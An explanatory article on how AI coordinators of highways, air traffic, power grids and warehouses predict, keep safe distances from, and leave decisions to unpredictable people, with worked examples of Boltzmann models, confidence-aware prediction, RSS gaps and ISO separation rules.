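# How AI systems that coordinate shared infrastructure should treat unpredictable people

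## The coordinator and the people it cannot control

A coordinator is an AI system that allocates space, time, speed or power among many users of shared infrastructure. Such systems set speed limits on highways, propose new routes for airliners, suggest ways to relieve overloaded power lines and send robots through warehouse aisles. They do not control the people who drive the cars, approve the routes, staff the control rooms and take goods off the shelves. These people use their own judgement, go at their own pace and sometimes do the task badly. How a coordinator should treat them is partly an engineering question about prediction and safe distances, and partly a question about who is entitled to decide.

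### Four settings

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 AI controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks one of five speed limits, from 30 to 70 miles per hour, for the sign above its stretch of road. The coordinator cannot control how fast people actually drive. In the simulator where the designers trained the controllers, they assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply, though those drivers also slow the cars behind them. Staff at the traffic management centre can cap the limits, for instance during roadworks.

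Software has even less power in American airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a planning tool called SMART in September 2026, and Pope (2026) describes the process in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. The tool draws on 200 data streams to find places where demand may exceed capacity. Specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. Air traffic controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated", according to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*.

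The grid example is a proposal from industry. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that recommends remedies when a power line carries more than its limit allows: switching connections, shifting generation, limiting consumption or drawing on batteries. An engineer in the control room chooses among them, while homes and businesses keep using electricity as they please. The engineer's time is limited because an overheated line expands until automatic protection disconnects it. The "last time to decide" is the time of disconnection minus the time a remedy needs. If the line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the engineer has 8 minutes to choose that remedy.

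A warehouse coordinator commands the robots but not the people who load them. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) tests, in simulation, a planner that assigns tasks to robots and plots their paths, while human pickers walk to the shelves and load each item. A robot stands still until the picker has finished, and in a narrow aisle it blocks the others. Most warehouses do not track their workers' positions because the hardware is expensive, so the planner receives only a yes-or-no signal of whether each robot is busy with a person. If it finds no workable plan in time, it halts every robot for that step while the people carry on. Halting is its fallback state, the action a machine takes when it cannot tell what to do. In some scenarios, planners that assume a warehouse without people completed less than a tenth of the tasks they completed at their best.

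### Participants, operators and on-the-spot authorities

The people in these scenes have different relationships to the machine. Participants use the shared space, and the coordinator does not control what they do there. The Nashville driver, the warehouse picker and a household that turns on its oven are all participants. They are entitled to safety and some room to act, but the coordinator does not have to obey them. A picker who lingers at a shelf, for example, has not given the robot an order.

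An operator, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a grid dispatcher, has formal responsibility for part of the system. Operators have a claim to make the decision themselves, and therefore to the information and time they need to make it. Their degree of control varies. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes a supervisor, who lets the system run and may interrupt it, from a gatekeeper, who must approve an action before the system can proceed. SMART's local managers are gatekeepers, while the traffic staff in Nashville are closer to supervisors. Operators may also doubt that the decision will stay with them. Alaska Airlines dispatchers were sceptical of similar software, and Bret Peyton of the airline said it took time to convince them that it was a decision aid and would not "run rogue" (OPB, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026).

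An on-the-spot authority is a person entitled to command the system's vehicles or machines where they are, usually a police officer waving cars through a red light. The officer works outside the control room and may not know that a coordinator exists, but is entitled to immediate obedience within the limits of the office. The vehicle has to distinguish an officer from someone else in a reflective vest, a problem that rarely arises with operators because the control room can check their identity in advance.

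One person can change roles within a minute. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) discusses a deployment at Volvo in which people could take manual control of the robots when something unexpected happened. A worker who does so with the site's permission changes from a participant to an authority. Speech will make the two roles even harder to tell apart. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports on a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. With such a machine, somebody has to decide in advance which remarks from which workers count as commands.

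### Five sources of unpredictability

A person is unpredictable to a coordinator when their actions don't match its human model, the mathematical description it uses of how people choose their actions. An observer with a better model, or a better view of the road, might have predicted the same act, so it matters where the mismatch comes from. Suppose a driver on a busy highway brakes hard from 60 miles per hour, and the roadside sensors show nothing ahead.

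Unpredictable behavior may be random variation. Drivers can't hold an exact speed, and they sometimes press a pedal harder than they meant to. The coordinator should leave a gap large enough to absorb this variation and otherwise not react. Li and colleagues similarly treat a picker's working time as varying around an average.

The driver may instead have a goal that the system has no record of, such as reaching an exit they are about to miss. The braking is then a clue to the driver's next move, and the system can help by opening a space in the exit lane. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) represents such goals as hidden variables that a robot can estimate from what the person does.

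The driver may also be braking because there is a mattress on the road. In that case the driver knows something the coordinator doesn't, and the coordinator should copy the driver by slowing the cars behind and lowering the speed limits upstream. Dismissing the braking as an error would be the most dangerous misreading of the five, because it would send more traffic towards the obstacle.

Sometimes, though, the braking is an error, because the driver has hit the wrong pedal, is drunk or is falling asleep. It looks just the same, but copying it achieves nothing. The danger is what the driver does next, so the cars nearby need wide gaps for the next several miles and the traffic centre needs to know. Other drivers break the rules deliberately, braking to punish a tailgater or to make an automated car stop because they have learned that it always will. The automated car still has to stop, but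 if the coordinator gives way every time and nothing else is done, the tactic will keep working. The remedy has to come from enforcement or from a change in the car's general policy.

These differences hardly matter in the first second, because the car behind must brake whatever the cause, but they do matter over the next minute, as the coordinator decides what to do with everybody else. A coarser division can be enough for that first reaction. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) groups people who are unaware of a robot with people who are unwilling to help keep things safe. The robot uses one yes-or-no variable, learned from people's actions, to separate this group from everyone else. This is sensible for steering clear, since neither sort of person can be relied on to step aside. It doesn't help the robot decide whether to sound a horn,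 which may alert unaware people but do little about unwilling ones.

### The problem in symbols

Let u stand for what the coordinator chooses (signs, routes, robot paths) and w for what people choose. The result has a cost J(u, w), in delay, energy, danger or some weighted sum of these. The coordinator picks u to make J small, but J depends on w as well. In Dragan's fuller version the person has a separate set of rewards, which also depend on both actions, and neither side necessarily knows the other's. Dragan gives three reasons for not solving this as a complete game: the computation is intractable, the game has many equilibria with no way to tell which one the person is playing, and people do not make everyday decisions like that anyway. Designers simplify, and most simplifications take one of these forms:

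- Plan for the expected w: choose the u with the lowest average J, weighting each w by the probability that the human model gives it.
- Plan for the worst w: choose the u whose highest possible J, over everything people might do, is lowest.
- Plan for a w that reacts: work out the person's best reply r(u) to each u, then choose the u with the lowest J(u, r(u)).

The scores in a junction experiment from *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) show how much these plans can differ. An automated car meets a human driver. The car scores 0 if it stops, 2 if it goes and the driver stops, and −8 if both go and it has to make an emergency stop. (Cost is the score with its sign reversed.) If the driver stops with probability q, the average score for going is 2q − 8(1 − q), or 10q − 8. A car that plans for the expected w therefore goes whenever q is above 0.8. A car that plans for the worst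 w always stops, because going could score −8 and stopping scores 0.

The driver also gets a score. Going scores 1 whatever the car does, while stopping scores 2 if the car also stops and 0 if the car goes. If the car stops with probability p, stopping scores the driver 2p on average, which is better than going when p is more than one half. If the driver knows p, the car does best by stopping slightly more than half the time, just often enough that drivers keep stopping.

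These scores also show how planning for average behaviour can fail. Suppose nine in ten drivers have stopped in the past. The car expects to gain a point by going, so it goes every time. Drivers now earn nothing by stopping, so they go too, and the car scores −8. The prediction fails because the earlier drivers were responding to a car that behaved differently.

Planning for the worst avoids that trap, and it also guards against dangers that can't be judged by distance alone. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot can still be some way from an obstacle and yet be unable to avoid it because of its speed or orientation. But planning for the worst can also leave a machine unable to act. Dragan describes automated cars that treat people as obstacles to keep clear of, and that get stuck at four-way stops or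 never manage to merge.

A car that plans for people's reactions can merge in front of another driver because it accounts for the driver's ability to slow down. In a driving-simulator study, Dragan's group found that such a car earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles. That reward was the car's own, however, and part of the gain may come from delaying the other driver. The standard leader-and-follower model, a Stackelberg game, also assumes that the robot moves and then the person replies. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) uses this model but notes that in practice both act at once. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that the model takes a lot of computation, since each candidate u typically requires a second optimisation to find the reply. People can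 also reply only to what they notice, and forklift drivers in the logistics study found the robots difficult to spot and their behaviour occasionally unpredictable.

Frequent replanning makes up for some of these faults. In an online study with 234 participants, Dragan's group compared a robot that kept to its original joint plan with one that recomputed the plan after each human move. Both robots relied on the false assumption that the person was a perfect collaborator, but teams with the replanning robot still finished significantly faster. Replanning cannot undo a collision, so designers often add a safety envelope, a limit on the machine's actions that its optimiser cannot override.

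### What "efficiency" measures

People have to choose what goes into J, and their choices differ across the four settings. On Interstate 24, the controllers' training reward has three terms. One penalises high limits in congested traffic, one rewards a smooth step-down in speed before the tail of a queue, and one rewards high limits when the road is clear. Safety is therefore already part of what the controllers optimise. The traffic centre also requires posted limits to stay near the actual speed of traffic so that officials can explain them to motorists, and it accepts that this rules out some unusual ways of dissolving stop-and-go waves.

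The FAA lists efficiency, predictability and system-wide performance as SMART's aims. The figures it has published are for time and fuel. It reports that 180 rerouted flights in the Washington area saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons each, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in all. These averages are the agency's own, and Pope notes that its announcement did not answer lawmakers' questions about safety testing and staff training.

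Grid engineers judge a coordinator by whether it clears overloads, uses renewable power instead of emergency output from thermal plants, and reduces the control room's workload. Li and colleagues count the tasks their warehouse completes before time runs out. That count doesn't include how far the pickers walk or how hurried they are, so a plan that wore them out could score well.

### Why let people choose at all

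There are three separate reasons why a coordinator should not treat each human choice as a disturbance to work around, though in principle it could if J contained everything that mattered and the human model were accurate.

People may know more than the AI. Mussi and colleagues describe railway staff who check the AI's rescheduling plans against context it lacks, and the driver who sees the mattress is in the same position. This is an empirical claim that may not always hold. Better sensors make it less likely to hold, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress, information overload and bias degrade human decisions in a crisis, which is also when events are most likely to exceed what the AI's designers assumed. The formal arguments for deference, a design in which the coordinator lets a human decision stand although its own calculation favours another, depend largely on how people's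 knowledge and judgment compare with the AI's.

People also bear responsibility, and Sharma and Pursiainen argue that handing operational decisions to a machine blurs it among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. A controller who must answer for a collision needs the power to prevent it, even if the software is on average the better judge. People also need time to use that power. If a grid recommendation arrives seconds before the deadline, the engineer is accountable for a choice they had no chance to make.

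Finally, people have a right to decide some things for themselves. A driver may prefer the slower road for its view, and a household may cook at six o'clock, without having to show that the choice is wise. The right ends where the choice endangers others. It also belongs mainly to participants. An air traffic manager has no private right to delay other people's flights, and a police officer's power to stop traffic comes with the office. If the right is included in J, it tends to become one more term that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. People who take the right seriously will want it to limit which u the coordinator may choose instead.

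When a person turns out to be wrong, some reasons for deferring to them no longer apply, but others still do. Suppose a local manager rejects a reroute and the flight loses the ten minutes that SMART had predicted. The manager did not know better in that instance but is still accountable for the sector, which is reason enough to leave the decision there. A driver who turns down a suggested detour and sits in a queue did not know better either, and is accountable to nobody for arriving late, but still had the right to choose the route.

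## Predicting people whose behaviour breaks the model

A coordinator that leaves choices to people still has to plan around what they will probably choose. A standard human model for this purpose assumes that people usually do what serves their goals and sometimes do something else. Engineers call it the Boltzmann model or the noisy-rational model. Every action a that a person could take in situation s gets a value Q(s, a), which scores how well it serves the goal that the designer attributes to the person. The probability of the action is proportional to exp(β × value):

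P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β, so a figure for β means little without the scale of the values.

Suppose a pedestrian can go straight or swerve, and going straight is worth 1 more. The probability of a swerve is then 1/(1 + e^β), which is 4.7% if β is 3 and 47.5% if β is 0.1.

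Researchers have traditionally interpreted β as a measure of how rational a person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats it as "model confidence", a measure of how well the model explains this person at this moment. Somebody who walks round a puddle of coffee is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks like a poor choice to a robot that hasn't detected the puddle, so β is low because the robot lacks information.

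### Confidence-aware prediction

Fisac and colleagues built their method around a small drone that crosses a room where someone is walking. The drone measures the person's movement and works out which action would have produced it. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate value of β, multiplying it by how probable that value made the observed action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. About ten candidate values are enough. Next the drone runs the Boltzmann formula forward in time for each candidate and averages the results, weighted by the updated probabilities, to map where the person may be at each future moment. Finally it looks for an efficient path that keeps the collision probability under a limit, sets off along it, and repeats the cycle as new measurements come in.

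The example of the pedestrian who may swerve shows how quickly belief can change. Suppose the initial belief is 90% on β = 3 and 10% on β = 0.1. The forecast chance of a swerve is the weighted average, 0.9 × 4.7% + 0.1 × 47.5%, or about 9%. If the pedestrian swerves, belief in the low β rises to about 53%, because a swerve is ten times as probable under the low β as under the high one. The forecast chance of another swerve rises to 27%. A second swerve raises these figures to about 92% and 44%. Belief in the high β recovers more slowly, because a straight step is only 1.8 times as probable under the high β. After the two swerves, the pedestrian has to take eight straight steps before belief in the low β is back down to 10%.

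The drone's collision limit was 1%, but the planner applies it only to the riskiest single moment of a flight because computing the risk of the whole flight takes too long. A flight with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk would be nearly 9% if the moments were independent. In practice they are not, since a person who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later. Fisac and colleagues accept that this shortcut underestimates the risk and rely on constant replanning to catch dangers it misses.

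### Forecasts that are confident and wrong

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking through three scenes, 48 walks in all, and replayed the recordings to a simulated drone. One version of the drone inferred β, and the other two kept it fixed, at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well.

In the second scene, people walked round a coffee spill that the drone had no record of. With β fixed at 10, the drone kept forecasting a straight walk, did not change course and came dangerously close. The version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than either of the others. In the third scene, people went on to a destination missing from the drone's list. The three versions kept similar distances, but inferring β saved several seconds. These results are good, but the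 test was narrow, with only one person at a time. Since the walks were recordings, nobody could step aside for the drone or be startled by it.

Inferring β can still lead to confident mistakes, because the belief rests on past behaviour. If the pedestrian in the example first takes ten straight steps, belief in the low β falls to 0.03%, and it then takes four swerves to make the low value the more likely one. Fisac and colleagues guard against this by letting the belief drift back towards an even spread between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. The problem is worse on a highway, where a vehicle travels many metres during a one-second delay. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* applies the same idea to vehicles. This 2023 paper identifies the start of a lane change as a moment when forecasts may get worse, because the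 predictor may not detect the manoeuvre in time.

A low β also doesn't show what caused it. β falls just as far when a driver brakes for a mattress as when a driver is dozing off, so the coordinator can't decide from β alone whether to slow the traffic upstream.

### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats departures from the best action as independent errors, but people have habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes route A to work four days running although route B is shorter. If the goal and β are fixed, the standard model still predicts route B on the fifth day. Inferring β helps, but even at β = 0 the two actions in the swerving example are equally likely, so the model can't give a pedestrian who always swerves more than a 50% chance of swerving.

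Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to policies instead. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. The probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the total value that someone following it can expect. Each observed action then makes some policies more credible and others less. In the swerving example a policy is a single number, the probability θ that this pedestrian swerves, and each policy is worth θ less than always going straight. If β is 3 and all values of θ start out equal apart from that, the forecasts for someone who keeps swerving compare as follows:

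| Swerves so far | Belief in β = 0.1 | Chance of another swerve, inferring β | Chance of another swerve, inferring the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 48% |
| 2 | 92% | 44% | 61% |
| 3 | 99% | 47% | 70% |
| 4 | over 99% | 47% | 76% |

The forecasts start at different values because β weighs single steps in one model and whole policies in the other. The first forecast levels off below 50% while the second keeps rising, and this difference matters more than where they start.

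Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' next moves no better than chance. The policy model did almost as well as a program trained to imitate other people playing the same game, and it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. However, the aim of the game is obvious, while a traffic coordinator would first have to find out where each driver wants to go. Automated cooks that used the policy model also worked better than cooks that used the standard one, but their partners were programs that imitated people.

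Some errors are common to most drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey, covers several driving models based on bounded rationality, in which people use rules of thumb and settle for a choice that is good enough. In models that draw on prospect theory, drivers overweight a small chance of a crash relative to the certain loss of a few seconds, which would explain why a driver lets an adequate gap go by. In other models, drivers adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they find acceptable, so they may speed up if a coordinator makes the road feel safer. Drift-diffusion models, which come from psychology, treat a decision as evidence that builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold. They can forecast when a driver will pull out as well as whether, and a merging car needs both predictions.

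The size of the error can also change with the situation. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that the same person can be predictable in one state and erratic in another. Drivers who have just taken back control from an automated system are a likely case. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models the first seconds after the handover, using pedal and steering movements that the researchers measured in a full-scale simulator.

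A planner can also train with artificial partners that have human limitations. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) trained programs to land a simulated spacecraft under delays taken from research on human physiology. These programs take 140 to 190 milliseconds on average to perceive something and act on it, need a pause before the next action, and miss small changes in speed and tilt.

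In a pilot study, 20 people played ten rounds each, and Simmons and colleagues compared their play with that of the programs on 22 features. The limited programs were a distance of 4.12 from the people and the unlimited ones 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited programs 1.62 times and the unlimited ones 6.12 times. The imitation was still incomplete, since people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt and the limited programs only 131. No one yet knows whether training with such partners makes a machine better at working with people. Simmons and colleagues have so far tested their trained agents only with other programs, and the agents did about as well as the best rival methods. A study with 100 people is still to come.

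### Does a better forecast help?

Designers can also train a neural network on recordings of how people move, without using a theory of choice. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that this takes a great deal of data and that what the network learns in one place may not apply in another. One precaution is to add a confidence parameter, β. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a method that switches between a high β, which leaves an existing predictor's forecast unchanged, and a low β, which spreads the forecast out when people do things to which the predictor gave a low probability.

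How accurately a machine predicts people is an uncertain guide to how well they work alongside each other. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people build towers of blocks at tables around a square 3.5 metres on each side, while a robot crossed their paths at up to 0.3 metres a second. Each pair did this five times, and the robot used a different predictor each time. One predictor ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep their current speed and direction. Another was a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians, and the last was CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robots share the work of avoiding each other. The analysis covers 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half in Toulouse.

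The constant-velocity rule made the smallest errors at both sites, averaging 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 in Toulouse, against 1.20 and 1.09 for the neural network. However, smaller errors were associated with slightly lower team productivity, and they had no clear relation to how uncomfortable or overworked people felt. Teams produced more with the robot that ignored people than with the neural network or CoHAN, although people felt more at ease with the neural network.

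Stratton and colleagues trace this to the way researchers score forecasts, usually by the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. Two forecasts with the same score can be wrong in different ways. If one underestimates the person's walking speed, the robot may try to pass in front and end up blocking the way. A coordinator's designers would do better to judge a predictor by how the machine behaves when using it.

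### Forecasts too wide to act on

A machine that becomes less confident in its predictions of people leaves them more room, which may be impossible in a crowd. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a wheeled robot and up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. The program infers β and the person's destination together, and it can produce 125 forecasts a second for one person. Speed matters because a robot and a pedestrian heading towards each other can close 24 centimetres in a tenth of a second. But with several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. The forecasts extended three seconds ahead, and in that time a person at a normal walking pace can reach any point within 4.3 metres. That circle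 has an area of 57 square metres, which is larger than the 52 square metres of the whole room.

Lu and colleagues got the robot moving by excluding fast movement from its predictions for anyone the camera detected as standing still. It then averaged 0.7 metres a second among five people. However, these predictions are wrong when someone standing still sets off suddenly, as people sometimes do. The experiments also produced some near misses, which Lu and colleagues put down to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed.

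Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes needless detours. One cause is growing uncertainty. The other, which *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also identifies, is that the planner doesn't account for people cooperating. Better forecasts of each individual can't fix this second cause. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, imagines people walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. Even with a perfect forecast of where each person would go if it weren't there, the robot would find no gap and would have to go all the way round, although the people would have let it through. In one real run, a robot tried so hard to get out of people's way that it hit a wall.

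People make room for one another, and a planner can include this in its forecast. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that first forecasts a range of paths for each person and for the robot. It then weighs every combination of paths, giving little probability to those in which any two paths come too close. In the most probable combination, the people and the robot each give way a little, and the robot follows its path from that combination.

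Researchers tested whether a robot moves through a crowd more safely when its planner assumes that people will cooperate with it. The robot had to cross six metres of lunchtime crowd in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months, they collected 488 runs with several planners and with human drivers. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and a member of staff had to stop the robot. The planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, often because it crept along the walls. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, and a simpler cooperative planner with no information about where people tended to go was unsafe in 28% of 89. This suggests that expecting cooperation mattered more than forecasting each person well.

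A third kind of planner drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever the way wasn't clear. It was always safe but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners that aimed to keep moving consistently failed. The staff member who walked near the robot probably affected the crowd's behaviour, but this happened with every planner, so it can't easily explain the gap between 63% and 19%.

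How much room people make for a robot depends on the setting. Stratton and colleagues measured how far each side changed course to avoid a collision, with positive scores for moving out of the way and negative scores for moving into it. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.18 and people scored 0.02. In Michigan the robot scored 0.03 and people scored −0.04, so on average people moved slightly further into its path. The Michigan robot weighed 25 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 227. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller one easier to ignore, though the sites also differed in other ways. CoHAN, which assumes that both sides give way equally, made the largest forecasting errors of any predictor in Michigan.

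A busy worker reaching for a block may be less accommodating towards a robot than a diner crossing a cafeteria would be. A planner can try to estimate how accommodating each person is from their movements, much as it estimates β. If it overestimates, it will steer towards someone who won't step aside, so designers also set distance limits that don't depend on the forecast.

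## Keeping a safe distance from people who may do anything

Engineers who don't want a machine's safety to depend on predicting people's behaviour add a safety filter. The machine's optimiser proposes an action. Before the motors or brakes receive it, the filter checks it against the worst thing anyone nearby could do within stated limits, such as walking straight at the machine at 1.6 metres a second. If the machine could still avoid a collision, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter blocks it or replaces it with the closest action that passes. The optimiser can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety guarantee depends on the filter, the sensors and the brakes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) covers the two main mathematical approaches to such filters, reachability and control barrier functions.

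A reachable set contains every position that a person could occupy at a given moment without exceeding the limits. For someone who can walk at up to 1.6 metres a second in any direction, it is a circle whose radius grows by 16 centimetres every tenth of a second. The filter calculates these circles for the time the robot needs to take its next step and then stop, and does the same for the robot's own body. If the person's and robot's sets never overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, the robot carries out the stop that the filter found to be safe one step earlier, so a safe stop is always available.

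In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the forecasts that covered most of the room extended three seconds ahead, but a reachable set only has to extend until the robot has stopped. If stopping takes half a second, the set is a circle with a radius of 80 centimetres and an area of 2 square metres. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a robot arm with this kind of filter can keep working with a person about 20 centimetres away, as long as sensors continuously measure the person's pose. Industry more often surrounds the arm with a curtain of light beams and stops it when anyone crosses them.

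A control barrier function is a quantity h that is positive while the situation is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only actions that make h fall no faster than α × h per second, where α is a constant the designer chooses. Suppose h is the distance to a person minus 1 metre, and α is 0.5. If the person is standing still 3 metres away, the robot may approach at 1 metre a second. At 2 metres it may move at half that speed, and at 1 metre it must stop. But if the filter assumes that the person may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, a robot 3 metres away must back away at 0.6 metres a second.

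### The gap between two cars

A warehouse robot that has stopped is fairly safe, but a car that stops on a highway is not, and its driver can't rule out every collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car with others on all sides can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set the weaker goal that an automated car should never cause a crash and should leave enough room to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

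Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the first rule gives a minimum gap:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

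If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_r: the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve afterwards
- b_f: the hardest braking that the front car may do

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

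Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 metres a second. If the front car may brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be at least 40.4 metres. If the front car will certainly brake no harder than 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, and a gap of 15.4 metres is enough.

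If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, the flow per lane is 3,600 × 20 / (gap + 5) vehicles an hour:

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Minimum gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,530 |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| No limit (it could stop dead) | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Not knowing whether the driver ahead will brake at 4 or at 8 m/s² therefore reduces the lane's capacity by more than half. A coordinator can't recover that capacity by predicting drivers better on average, since the gap depends on the hardest braking it has to allow for. It could restrict an automated car ahead to gentle braking, but that car would then be unable to brake hard for a child in the road. If better brakes ensure that the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.8 metres is enough even behind an unpredictable driver,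 though the rear car's passengers and the car behind it would have to cope with a much harsher stop.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to brake at b_r or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This prevents collisions because two cars can't collide unless the gap first becomes unsafe, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same result, for movement along the lane, in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems. In traffic, the car calculates its permitted acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the lowest figure, so the check remains quick even on a crowded road.

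Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer proof to test driving because testing would take so many miles. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that an automated car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

### Robots within reach of people

Factories use a similar rule for robot arms that work near people. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, and engineers call it speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to stay at least this far from a person:

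S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives sample values for a small robot arm. S_h is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops. A person moving at 0.8 metres a second covers 18.4 centimetres if the robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 to stop. S_r, the distance the robot moves before it starts braking, is 2.4 centimetres at 0.3 metres a second. S_s, its braking distance, is about 2.3 centimetres if it slows at a steady rate. C allows 8 centimetres for how far a hand can intrude before the sensors detect it. Z_d and Z_r allow 2 centimetres each for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. The total is about 35 centimetres, and the person's movement makes up more than half of it.

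The assumed speed of 0.8 metres a second suited a small workspace. A related standard for placing safety sensors, ISO 13855, uses 1.6 metres a second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). At those speeds, the small arm would have to stay 53 centimetres from a walking person and 63 from a reaching hand.

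A robot can also slow down to keep working at close range. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the distance rule into a speed limit and uses it to replan the arm's path around a person. If S is the present distance, v_h the person's speed towards the robot, a_s the robot's braking rate, T_r its reaction time and C the allowance for sensor error, the robot's top speed towards the person is:

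v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s T_r)² + 2 a_s (S − C)) − a_s T_r − v_h

If a robot brakes at 2 m/s², reacts in 0.1 seconds and has 10 centimetres of sensor error, and a person nearby may walk at 1.6 m/s, its speed limit is 1.39 m/s when the person is 2 metres away, 0.69 m/s at 1 metre and zero at 26 centimetres. If the person 2 metres away were certain to stand still, the robot could move at 2.56 m/s, nearly twice as fast.

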